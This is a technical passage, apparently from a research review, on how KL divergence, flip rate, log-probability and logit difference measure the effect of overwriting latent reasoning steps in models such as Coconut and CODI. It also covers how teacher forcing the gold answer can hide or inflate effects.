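Cywinski and colleagues also checked whether the answer changed in the right direction. If the fifth vector normally represents 16 and is replaced with one that represents 20, the model should answer 28 instead of 24. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. One reason is that the model still has access to the question, so it can partly recalculate the result. When they hid the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors brought accuracy back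 to about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

This is the clearest evidence that specific latent steps hold specific intermediate results. An influence matrix for these problems should have its highest values in the rows for the steps that hold 8 and 16. Cywinski and colleagues count a vector that the model produces before its six latent iterations, so their step numbers may be one ahead of Li and colleagues'. The location of the first result also fits the flip-rate curves that peak in the middle.

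Two findings about the last steps appear to conflict. Cywinski and colleagues could replace the last two vectors with random ones without reducing accuracy, while Li and colleagues found that later steps often made more GSM8K questions solvable. Problem length could explain the difference. A problem with two intermediate results may not need the last steps, while some GSM8K problems require up to eight calculations.

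Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for intermediate results in a wider range of arithmetic problems. They searched the ten most probable tokens at each latent step for a complete correct solution, and allowed numbers from the question to fill in missing inputs. They found such a solution for 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the Llama version and the two CODI models. Solutions taken from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, even when they counted the best of five.

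Decoding a number doesn't show that it comes from latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model that has fixed, learned tokens in place of latent steps, so it never feeds its own hidden states back in. With GPT-2, they decoded correct intermediate results from this control more often than from CODI. The order was also unreliable, because in every model the positions of latent steps matched those of the corresponding written steps much less closely at later steps.

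Liang and Pan found that the step-by-step pattern breaks down in problems with four or more calculations, where they could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results. Their problems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as on a clock, and the pattern also depended on that value. When numbers wrap around at 50, multiplying by 10 turns many different inputs into the same output, so the model can discard some of its earlier results. When they wrap around at a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero preserves all the information. Accuracy was lower with prime numbers, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to decode.

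Li and colleagues average their matrices over GSM8K problems of different lengths, which could hide patterns like these. If the model uses reasoning steps 3 and 5 for a problem with two calculations but every step for a longer problem, the average matrix describes neither case. If researchers saved the values for each question, they could build a separate matrix for each number of calculations without running the model again. If Cywinski and colleagues' findings carry over to GSM8K, the rows with the highest values should change as the problems get longer.

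## How does the divergence differ from flip rate, log-probability and other measures of effect?

Two measures can disagree about which of two interventions had the larger effect, even when a researcher calculates both from the same runs. Li and colleagues report flip rates alongside their influence matrices, and other researchers use log-probabilities, logit differences or other divergences. The main options are:

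| Measure | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The answers the two runs actually give | Did the model's answer change? |
| Change in log-probability | The log-probability of the gold answer in each run | By what factor did the correct answer become more or less likely? |
| Change in logit difference | The logit of the correct answer minus that of one chosen wrong answer | Did the model shift between these two answers? |
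| KL, baseline first | The full distributions, weighted by the baseline | How much less likely did the baseline's predictions become? |
| KL, intervened run first | The full distributions, weighted by the intervened run | How unlikely were the new predictions in the baseline? |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Both distributions with their midpoint | How well could an observer tell from one token which run produced it? |

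A logit difference is a log-ratio of probabilities, $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$, because the softmax denominator cancels. If there are only two possible answers, it is the log-odds of the correct answer.

### The same changes under each measure

Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and an intervention changes the probability of the correct one (all values invented, divergences in nats):

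| Probability of the correct answer | KL, baseline first | KL, intervened first | Jensen–Shannon | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference | Answer flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.102 | +0.588 | +2.20 | tied at baseline |
| 0.50 to 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.102 | −1.609 | −2.20 | tied at baseline |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | −0.040 | −0.08 | yes |
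| 0.99 to 0.60 | 0.459 | 1.175 | 0.143 | −0.501 | −4.19 | no |

The first two interventions have opposite effects on the correct answer but identical divergences. The gold answer only determines the text that both runs read, and no term in the KL formula marks it as correct. A high value in an influence matrix could therefore come from a step whose removal helps the model.

The last two rows show how weakly KL tracks flips. A change with a KL of 0.0008 nats flips the answer, while one with a KL more than 500 times larger doesn't. With the baseline first, KL is also higher for the change from 0.50 to 0.90 than for the change from 0.99 to 0.60, but the other two divergences and the logit difference give the opposite order.

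KL is the average fall in log-probability over all possible tokens, weighted by their baseline probabilities, whereas the change in log-probability covers only the correct token. If the baseline is calibrated (answers with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time) and the intervention adds no information about which answer is correct, then over many questions the average fall in the log-probability of a one-token gold answer equals the average KL. In the first two rows of the table, for example, the log-probability rises by 0.588 on one question and falls by 1.609 on the other, an average fall of 0.511. The average can therefore fall without most questions getting worse.

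The change in log-probability can also miss an effect completely. Suppose 360 has a probability of 0.70 in both runs of the employee problem, but 240 falls from 0.25 to 0.05 while 180 rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.32 nats, although the log-probability of 360 hasn't changed and the model still answers 360. This shift matters to someone tracing which intermediate results a step carries, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the step helps the model get the right answer.

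### What a small divergence rules out

Pinsker's inequality limits how far probabilities can move when KL is small. For any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$|p(S) - q(S)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where $p$ is the baseline distribution and $q$ the intervened one. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, no answer or group of answers can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points. At 0.0008 nats the limit is 2 points, which is exactly the shift from 0.51 to 0.49. From 2 nats upwards, the inequality says nothing, because the limit is 100 points.

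*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the inequality to justify a training method for written reasoning. The method masks one token of the reasoning at a time and calculates the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the answer without and with the mask. If the divergence is close to zero, masking the token can't have changed the probability of a correct answer by much, whichever answers the grader accepts.

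Averaging over tokens weakens this guarantee. In the text "The answer is 360", the whole divergence could fall on one of the four tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats allows 0.08 nats at the number and a shift of up to 20 percentage points there. Similarly, when the divergence is averaged over questions, the inequality still limits the average shift, but the shift on a single question can be much larger.

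The inequality also implies that confident answers are expensive to flip. With two possible answers, a flip requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0002 nats if the baseline probability of the preferred answer is 0.51, 0.082 nats if it is 0.70, and 0.49 nats if it is 0.95. (These are the exact minimums, which are slightly higher than those from Pinsker's inequality.) With more answers, the cheapest way for the runner-up to overtake the leader is for the two to meet halfway. In the employee problem, with 360 at 0.70 and 240 at 0.15, they meet at 0.425, and the cost is

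$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.425} + 0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.425} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

The same disturbance can therefore flip more answers in an uncertain model than in a confident one. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found lower flip rates for stronger base models.

A large divergence does not necessarily mean that the model's answer changes. If an intervention raises the probability of the preferred answer from 0.60 to 0.999999, the model gives the same answer with more confidence, yet the KL divergence is 4.85 nats. The divergence is large because the probability of the other answer falls from 0.40 to one in a million.

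Even a rare outcome can contribute a lot to the divergence. Raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999999 gives 0.082 nats, the same as lowering it from 0.70 to 0.50, though most readers would call the second change much larger. A researcher who sees a high value can check for this by listing the tokens that contribute most to the sum.

### Small changes and the shape of the curve

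For small interventions, KL grows with the square of the change. Suppose the intervention adds $\delta_i$ to the logit of token $i$. Substituting the softmax into the KL formula gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2,$$

where $\bar\delta = \sum_i p_i \delta_i$ is the average change. The approximation holds when the changes are small, and its right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes under the baseline probabilities. Halving every $\delta_i$ therefore divides the divergence by about four.

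For larger changes, the growth slows until it is roughly linear. If the baseline gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has the rest, pushing down the logit of the correct answer has these effects:

| Fall in the logit | Probability of the correct answer | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.10 |
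| 8 | 0.006 | 4.61 |

On a graph, this curve looks flat at first and then steep, although the logit falls at a constant rate. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, which tests whether GPT-2 tolerates small disturbances to its internal states. They gradually pushed an early-layer state in one direction and looked for a plateau where the output barely changed. But KL showed a plateau and then a sharp rise even when they applied the push at the final layer, where no later layer could correct it. They therefore relied mainly on the straight-line distance between final-layer states. They suggest that the logarithm in KL, or possibly the softmax, produces the shape. KL's quadratic growth for small changes explains the flat part.

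Someone who plots the KL divergence against the amount of noise added to a latent step could make the same mistake and conclude that the model ignores noise below some threshold. Plotting the square root of the divergence helps, because the square root grows in proportion to the noise when the noise is small.

Because the divergence grows quadratically, the divergences from separate interventions also don't sum to the divergence from both together. Suppose the correct answer has a baseline probability of 0.70 out of two possible answers, and overwriting either of two latent steps lowers its logit by 0.2. Each intervention alone gives 0.0043 nats. If overwriting both lowers the logit by 0.4, the divergence is 0.018 nats, about four times as much rather than twice. If one intervention instead raises the logit by 0.2 and the other lowers it by 0.2, each alone still gives about 0.004 nats, but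 together they give zero.

This affects the summaries of the influence matrix. The sum of the cells doesn't equal the effect of overwriting everything, and a cell with four times the divergence of another may reflect a logit change only twice as large. In the four-step example matrix, taking the square root of every cell before normalizing lowers the locality from 0.75 to 0.63, closer to the uniform value of 0.50. Both values are valid, but they measure influence on different scales.

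The KL divergence also depends on the baseline's confidence. Lowering the logit of the correct answer by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.031 nats if the answer's baseline probability is 0.50, but only 0.0015 nats if it is 0.99. Larger interventions can reverse this pattern. In the earlier example, an intervention halved the probability of 360, from 0.20 to 0.10 at an early readout and from 0.90 to 0.45 at a late one. The KL divergence was ten times larger at the late readout. The change in logit difference was three times larger (2.40 compared with 0.81), and the log-probability fell by 0.69 at both. The late readout is therefore more sensitive by the first two measures, but not by log-probability.

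### Why the gradient is zero

An influence matrix for six latent steps takes few enough runs that a researcher can perform every intervention. Testing the parts inside the network takes many more. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), and overwriting them individually would take one run per connection.

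Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all these effects at once. It treats the effect of an intervention as a straight line and uses calculus to find its slope. If $e$ is an internal value in the baseline run, $e'$ is its replacement and $M$ is the measure of effect, then

$$M(e') - M(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial e},$$

with the gradient taken at the baseline. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to every connection in a model using two forward passes and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients.

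The shortcut fails completely when $M$ is the KL divergence from the baseline. Differentiating the exact formula above with respect to the change in one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \delta_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

Before any intervention, $q$ equals $p$, so these derivatives are all zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every internal value is also zero, so the estimated effect is zero for every connection, however important. The gradient must also be zero because KL can't be negative and equals zero at the baseline, which makes the baseline a minimum. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using other measures, such as the logit difference.

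Hanna and colleagues solve it with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs instead of taking it only at the baseline. They blend the embeddings of the original and altered inputs in different proportions, run the model on each blend, and calculate

$$(e' - e)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{blend } k}.$$

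They use $m = 5$. The last blend is the original input itself, so with KL only four of the five gradients contribute.

In the previous table's example, lowering the logit by 4 gives a true KL divergence of 1.10 nats. The gradient at the baseline predicts 0. Averaging the gradients at falls of 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0 predicts 0.83. This is a quarter too low because the curve is steepest beyond a fall of 3.2, but it is good enough to separate a large effect from a negligible one.

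Hanna and colleagues used the scores to find circuits, small parts of a network that can do a task by themselves. They tested six simple language tasks on GPT-2 small, such as naming the category that "diamonds" belong to. On that task, integrated gradients with KL found a circuit of 2,000 connections that fully matched the model's performance, while ordinary attribution patching got halfway to matching it. Hanna and colleagues caution that a circuit could score well by leaving out components that normally hurt performance.

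By November 2026, the combination was established enough that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, used it as one of six baselines for a new circuit-finding method, which they tested on twelve tasks.

A fast version of the method in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* avoids the zero gradient in another way, by adding a little random noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens before taking the gradient of the KL divergence. Training takes 1.4 times as long per token as with the standard method, compared with 4.2 times for masking each token in turn. A researcher could use either technique to find which of the several hundred numbers in a latent step have the most influence.

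### Advice from earlier patching studies

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared measures on tasks where researchers already knew much of the circuit. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers also knew that two of the model's attention heads lower the probability of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence so that the model usually got it wrong, then replaced one head's output with its output on the original sentence and measured the change.

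Logit difference and KL both picked out the two harmful heads, but probability missed one of them. The altered sentence had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely enough to stand out from the other heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, advise against probability and call KL a reasonable choice.

Their version of KL can be positive or negative, unlike Li and colleagues'. It is the divergence of the altered run from the original, minus the divergence that remains after pasting in the head's output. A positive value means the head moved the predictions back towards the original, and a negative value means it moved them further away. They can measure direction because they compare three runs. Li and colleagues compare only two, so any change counts as a move away from the baseline.

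*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also favors logit difference. It argues that each component of a transformer adds to the logits, so a component can easily raise a logit difference by a fixed amount. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The guide recommends KL for comparing the full output, but warns that KL also picks up variation that may not matter for the task. It advises calculating several measures, because they take little computation once the model has run. Flip rates and other all-or-nothing measures are better for confirming a result than for exploring, since they can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the answer over the threshold.

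This advice carries over only partly to latent reasoning. Logit difference compares the right answer with one specific wrong answer. "John" is the obvious wrong answer when the right one is "Mary", but a math problem has countless wrong answers. The researcher could use the baseline run's second most probable answer, though the intervention may shift probability to a different one. Logit difference can also give a false positive, according to the guide. If the wrong answer starts with the higher logit, damage that evens out the logits will look like an improvement.

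### Practice in 2026

In more recent studies, researchers choose between KL and log-probability according to what they want to preserve. Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, build models of intermediate size by replacing layers of a small model with layers of the larger model it was trained to imitate. To decide which layers to replace first, they choose the replacement that brings the predictions closest to the large model's, as measured by KL. On two of the three main models they tested, this order beat all 200 random orders, and on the third it beat all but one.

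They considered accuracy, perplexity and cosine distance as alternatives to KL. Accuracy depends on the choice of task and gives only one number per question. Perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability of a text, measures how well a model predicts the text but not whether it still resembles the large model. In practice, perplexity and KL correlated strongly. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of hidden-state vectors, did worse than KL.

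In this application, the lack of a direction is an advantage because the large model is the target, so every deviation from it is an error. The baseline run of a latent-reasoning model may itself be wrong, so a deviation from it is not necessarily an error.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* includes the most direct comparison of KL with log-probability. It tested which reasoning tokens matter by replacing one token at a time with the model's second choice, letting the model finish, and recording whether the answer changed from correct to incorrect. It then ranked the tokens by three scores that take less compute. KL over the answer positions identified the most tokens whose replacement had made the answer incorrect, followed by KL at the last position and then the fall in the answer's average log-probability.

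Their explanation is that a single log-probability leaves out changes among the other answers. The ranking supports using KL to find steps that can flip an answer, though their best score averages the logits over the answer positions and then calculates one divergence, instead of averaging one divergence per token. They also trained models with each score, but the GSM8K accuracies (92.0%, 91.5% and 91.0%) were too close to add much evidence.

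Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, use log-probability to score a step of written reasoning. They briefly train the model to make that step less likely, then measure how much the average log-probability of a fixed answer changes. The fixed answer is the one the original model gives when made to answer just before the step. They take the absolute value of the change, so their score can't distinguish help from harm either.

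They then checked the score against flips. They subtracted the natural flip rate from the flip rate after the intervention. The natural flip rate is how often the unaltered model's sampled answers disagree. Steps with high scores caused many more of these excess flips than steps with low scores. This subtraction is worth doing in any study with sampled answers.

### Which measures to report together

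Token-averaged KL should be reported with the signed change in the gold answer's log-probability, averaged over the same tokens. Both runs' probabilities for every gold token are already available, so calculating this change requires no extra model runs. Each cell of an influence matrix would then show how much the model's predictions changed and whether the correct answer became more or less likely. A high KL with little change in log-probability suggests a shift among wrong answers, a disturbed template, or gains and losses that cancel out across questions. Reporting the share of questions on which the log-probability rose would help distinguish cancellation from the other two.

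Flip rate is best reported with a breakdown of the flips into correct to wrong, wrong to correct and wrong to wrong, and with a measure of the baseline's confidence, such as the average gap between the probabilities of its two most probable answers. Without the confidence measure, a low flip rate could mean either that the step has little influence or that the model was too confident for one step to change its answer. A low flip rate with a high KL suggests the second explanation.

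Logit difference is most useful alongside KL when a study compares different readout steps, where the baseline's confidence varies, or uses multiple-choice questions, where the wrong answers are known in advance. Reversed KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence add less information because neither shows which way the predictions moved. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is still a good check on whether a few extreme questions dominate a cell, because it has an upper limit.

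## When does forcing the gold answer hide or distort an effect?

Teacher forcing can make two runs look alike after the point where their outputs would have differed. In the employee problem with separate digits, the KL divergence between the runs is 0.378 nats at the first digit. Both runs are then given the gold digit "3" and predict "6" and then "0", so the divergence at those positions is about zero. The average over the three digits is therefore only 0.126 nats, although the intervened run would have generated 240 on its own.

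The two zeros are correct, because the intervention doesn't change what comes next once the answer starts with 3. But including them in the average makes the effect look weak, even though the "3" has already settled those two positions. Adding up the divergences at the number's positions, or reporting them one by one, avoids this.

### Which models split their answers

Of the three base models Li and colleagues use, Qwen3 is the most exposed to this problem because it splits every number into digits. Newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). GPT-2 falls in between. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, and that a Llama 3 model of the size Li and colleagues use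 has them for all 1,000. Llama 3 has the same problem with longer numbers, such as 54,000, because it splits them into groups of three digits.

Averaging may dilute the effect in Qwen3 slightly more than it would if the digits were the only extra tokens. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the earlier Qwen2.5 also uses a separate token for the space before a number. If Qwen3 does the same, "The answer is 360" has seven tokens, and 0.378 nats at the first digit becomes an average of 0.054.

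Normalizing the influence matrix mostly cancels this dilution between models, but not between questions within one model. If an intervention shifts only the first digit, by 0.378 nats, on two questions with answers 5 and 360, the average over the answer's digits is three times as high for 5 as for 360. The matrix for a model that gives each digit its own token therefore gives extra weight to questions with short answers.

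### Text that fills in for the reasoning

Supplying correct digits can also raise the probability of later digits that don't depend on them. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on multiplication without written reasoning. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Yet for products of two five-digit numbers, supplying the correct earlier digits raised the models' confidence in the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral-7B.

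These are old models, and part of the gain may have to do with the answer's length. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama models' most common output in place of the sixth digit was the end of the answer. But the result shows that a prediction late in a forced answer can depend heavily on the forced text.

In some tasks, the answer depends on one decision, and once the forced text includes that decision, the rest follows. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such path-finding task, from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). The model reads a map on which several paths lead away from a starting point, and must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first node after the start requires a choice, because each later node has just one successor. Models trained on the task with ordinary next-token prediction found the correct path 50% of the time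 with two paths, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, which is no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that because training feeds the model the correct earlier nodes, it can learn to look up each next node on the map without learning to plan. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

On answers like these, token-averaged KL also depends on the answer's length, even when the intervention reduces accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a model always picks the correct path out of two, and an intervention reduces it to guessing. The divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, at the decision and zero at every other node. If the scored path has five nodes, the average is 0.139 nats, and if it has ten, the average is 0.069. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both cases.

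### Inflated scores in other fields

Researchers in model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, have often tested their methods with teacher forcing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They edited Llama-3-8b to correct its answers to 3,000 questions, then calculated the share of answer tokens that the edited model got right with and without teacher forcing. They cut the output to the length of the correct answer in every condition, so the two scores in each pair differ only in whether the model predicted each token from the correct preceding tokens or its own.

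| Editing method | Question only, forced | Question only, free | With instructions, forced | With instructions, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |

Forcing makes little difference when the prompt is exactly the question used for the edit. The average score over the five methods is 0.97 with forcing and 0.93 without it. When task instructions precede the question, the average falls to 0.80 with forcing and 0.61 without it. Forcing therefore inflates the score more when the model is more likely to go wrong on its own.

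Yang and colleagues' main result is a much larger drop, from about 96% under the usual tests to 38.5% under realistic ones, but forcing is only one of its causes. The realistic tests also add instructions, let the model generate until it stops on its own, and use another language model to judge the whole answer. Letting the model stop on its own lowered scores more than removing the forced tokens did, for every method tested without instructions and four of the five tested with them. Without instructions, for example, FT-M fell from 1.000 to 0.202 because the edited model often repeated itself or added something false after giving the correct answer. A divergence measured only up to the last token of the gold answer would miss this too.

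A good edit should also leave unrelated facts unchanged. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined the usual tests of this, using an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,000 factual questions. The model's own answer agreed with the dataset's answer on 33% of the questions. When the dataset's answer was forced, the model predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on the questions where it had agreed and 37.6% on the others. The forced score therefore hardly separated facts the model could state from facts it couldn't. One reason is that some answer tokens can be predicted from the ones before them. After "Massachusetts", a model will often predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

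In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained and tested models meant to turn electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) into text. They used recordings of people reading, and also random numbers. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence. With forcing, a model built on the language model BART scored 39.3 on real recordings and 39.7 on random numbers. Without forcing, it scored 13.7 and 14.2, and its output often began with "He was" regardless of the sentence.

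Random input matched real input with or without forcing, so forcing didn't cause the match. But forcing tripled the scores, which made a model that ignored the recordings look as if it partly worked. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, 2026) found the same match on the same data across eight models. They attributed it partly to the data, because EEG signals for the same sentence vary between days and the older recordings don't repeat sentences across sessions. When they tested the models without forced text on their own recordings, which do repeat sentences across sessions, all eight scored higher with real EEG than with noise.

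### Comparing two runs instead of scoring one

These inflated scores all measure one model against a correct answer. Token-averaged KL instead compares two runs on the same text, so a boost that both runs receive doesn't by itself produce a high value. The EEG results support this. When Jo and colleagues gave random numbers as test input to the BART model they had trained on real recordings, its teacher-forced score went from 39.31 to 39.34. Either score alone would suggest that the model could read EEG to some extent, but the tiny difference between them indicates that it made almost no use of the recordings.

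However, a shared boost doesn't cancel completely in a KL divergence. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one has a probability of 0.70 in the baseline run and 0.30 in the intervened run. The divergence is 0.34 nats. If the forced text then adds 4 to the correct token's log-odds in both runs, the probabilities rise to 0.992 and 0.959, and the divergence falls to 0.021 nats, a sixteenth of its previous value. The intervention changes the logit difference by 1.69 in both cases. The lower divergence accurately describes how far the predictions differ after that text, but it understates how much the overwritten step contributes to the token.

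Forcing the gold answer may also help one run more than the other. In the path-finding example, the baseline run already predicted the whole path with certainty, so the forced nodes did not improve its predictions. In the intervened run, information about the correct path had been lost, and the first forced node restored it. The more an intervention removes information that the answer text also contains, the more the forced text restores before the later positions are scored.

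Comparing two teacher-forced runs also can't show what happens after a mistake, because both runs receive the gold tokens regardless of what the model predicts. In Yang and colleagues' test with task instructions, WISE's score fell from 0.838 to 0.592 when the edited model's predictions were conditioned on its own output instead of the gold answer. Forcing would similarly understate the effect of an intervention that leaves a latent-reasoning model prone to the same kind of error, especially if the answers are sentences.

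### Questions the baseline run gets wrong

If the baseline run gives the wrong answer, the gold answer is text that the model wouldn't have written. This is common on GSM8K, where Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama got 55% to 67% of the questions wrong in Aswal and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues average their matrices over the evaluation set and don't mention separating out the questions that the baseline run answers correctly.

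With one-token answers, including the single letters of CommonsenseQA, this does little harm, because the divergence already covers every possible answer.

When each digit is a separate token, the measure can miss a changed answer. Suppose the baseline model starts its answer with "2" with probability 0.9 and "3" with probability 0.1. After "2", it gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. The intervention swaps the probabilities of "4" and "5" after "2" and changes nothing else. The model's answer then goes from 240 to 250, but the forced text is 360, which starts with "3", so the divergence is zero at every digit.

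The measure can also overstate an effect. If the swap comes after "3" instead, the measure counts it at full weight, even though the baseline run starts its answer with "3" only 10% of the time.

A simple remedy is to score the baseline run's own answer. In the example where 240 becomes 250, forcing 240 gives 1.758 nats at the second digit, or 0.586 averaged over the answer's tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* does something similar for written reasoning, by scoring an answer the original model gave. For an influence matrix, the researcher has to generate a baseline answer at each readout step, because the answer may change as the reasoning continues. Cells in the same column are still scored on the same text.

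Using the baseline run's own answer instead of the gold answer measures how much a step affects predictions along the answer the model gives, rather than along the correct one. It also makes the change in log-probability harder to interpret. The baseline's own answer has little room to become more probable, so most interventions will seem harmful. The baseline's own answer is therefore better for the KL divergence, and the gold answer is better for the signed change in log-probability.

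Researchers who want to use the gold answer for every question can calculate one matrix for the questions the baseline run gets right and another for those it gets wrong. If the two matrices look similar, the questions it gets wrong probably aren't distorting the result. If they differ, the cause could be the forced text, or the model could be reasoning differently on hard questions. Scoring the baseline's own answers to the questions it gets wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

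### Other wordings and unfamiliar templates

A correct answer can often be worded in several ways, but the dataset contains only one. Liu and colleagues found that even when the model agreed with the dataset's answer, its response matched the exact wording 0.5% of the time on one dataset and 35.7% on another. The problem is probably smaller for latent-reasoning models on GSM8K, because they learned to answer with a bare number in a fixed format. But a model may still write 1,800 where the dataset has 1800, or 1/2 where it has 0.5.

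An intervention that only changes the wording can produce a high divergence. Suppose the baseline run starts its answer with "Massachusetts" 80% of the time and "MIT" 20% of the time, and the intervention reverses these probabilities. The divergence at the first token is 0.83 nats, although the model names the same university either way. If the researcher adds up the probabilities of all equivalent answers before comparing the runs, the divergence is zero. Adding them up is practical when there are few possible wordings, as with numbers. For longer answers, the researcher would have to generate some from each run and group them by meaning.

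Liu and colleagues propose avoiding fixed wordings in model editing by calculating the KL divergence between the original and edited models at the last token of the question, before the answer starts. This worked much better than the forced score in their tests. As they weakened a setting that protects unrelated facts, the divergence rose from 0.05 to 1.03 nats, while the forced token accuracy stayed between 39% and 43%. They acknowledge that a single position can't capture longer-range effects or other valid ways to continue.

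For latent-reasoning models, the measured position has to come after the answer template. Just after its latent steps, a CODI model predicts "The", and that prediction contains almost no information about the number. Even at the right position, one prediction isn't enough if the model tokenizes numbers digit by digit, because competing answers can share a first digit, as 360 and 340 do.

Anyone who applies the measure to a new model should match the template to that model's training, as Li and colleagues do. The surrounding text can matter a lot. In the editing results, adding instructions before the question lowered GRACE's forced score from 0.998 to 0.412. To check a template, the researcher can look at the probabilities the baseline run gives to the template's words. If they are all close to 1, forcing them changes little. The researcher should also tokenize the template and answer as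 one string, since tokenizing them separately and then joining them can lose or misplace the space before the number.

### Checking against free generation

The most direct check is to let both runs write their own answers and see whether they differ. Li and colleagues' flip rates make this comparison for the final answer, but not for the earlier readout steps. If the model always picks the most probable token, one answer per run is enough because there is no sampling noise. Covering all 15 cells and 1,319 GSM8K questions would take about 26,000 short answers, including those from the baseline runs, but a few hundred questions would be enough to find a serious problem.

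Forcing the gold answer may hide an effect on questions where the answer changes although the forced divergence is close to zero. With a one-token answer, this can happen only when two answers were nearly tied in the baseline run. If it happens when one answer was clearly the most likely in the baseline run, the intervention changed predictions that forcing the gold answer doesn't measure, as in the shift from 240 to 250. Measuring the divergence over the baseline run's own answer on those questions should then show the change.

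## How much depends on the choice of intervention and readout?

Token-averaged KL measures the effect of one particular overwrite, not the importance of a reasoning step in general. Li and colleagues compute their influence matrices by replacing latent steps with zeros, and a different replacement could give different values for the same model and questions. The values also depend on how the researcher gets an answer from the model at each readout step.

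### Six ways to overwrite a step

Li and colleagues compared six replacements, or operators. In the table, $\mu$ is a model's average latent state on a dataset, $\mu_t$ is its average at step $t$, and $\sigma\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a fixed scale $\sigma$.

| Operator | Replacement for $h_t$ | What remains of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Global mean | $\mu$ | What all latent states have in common |
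| Step mean | $\mu_t$ | What states at step $t$ have in common |
| Noise on the state | $h_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | The whole state, blurred |
| Noise on the global mean | $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ | As for the global mean, blurred |
| Noise on the step mean | $\mu_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | As for the step mean, blurred |

Replacing a state with the step mean removes what is specific to the question but keeps what is common to all questions at that step. Replacing it with zeros removes both. Adding noise to the original state mainly tests how much precision the model needs in that state.

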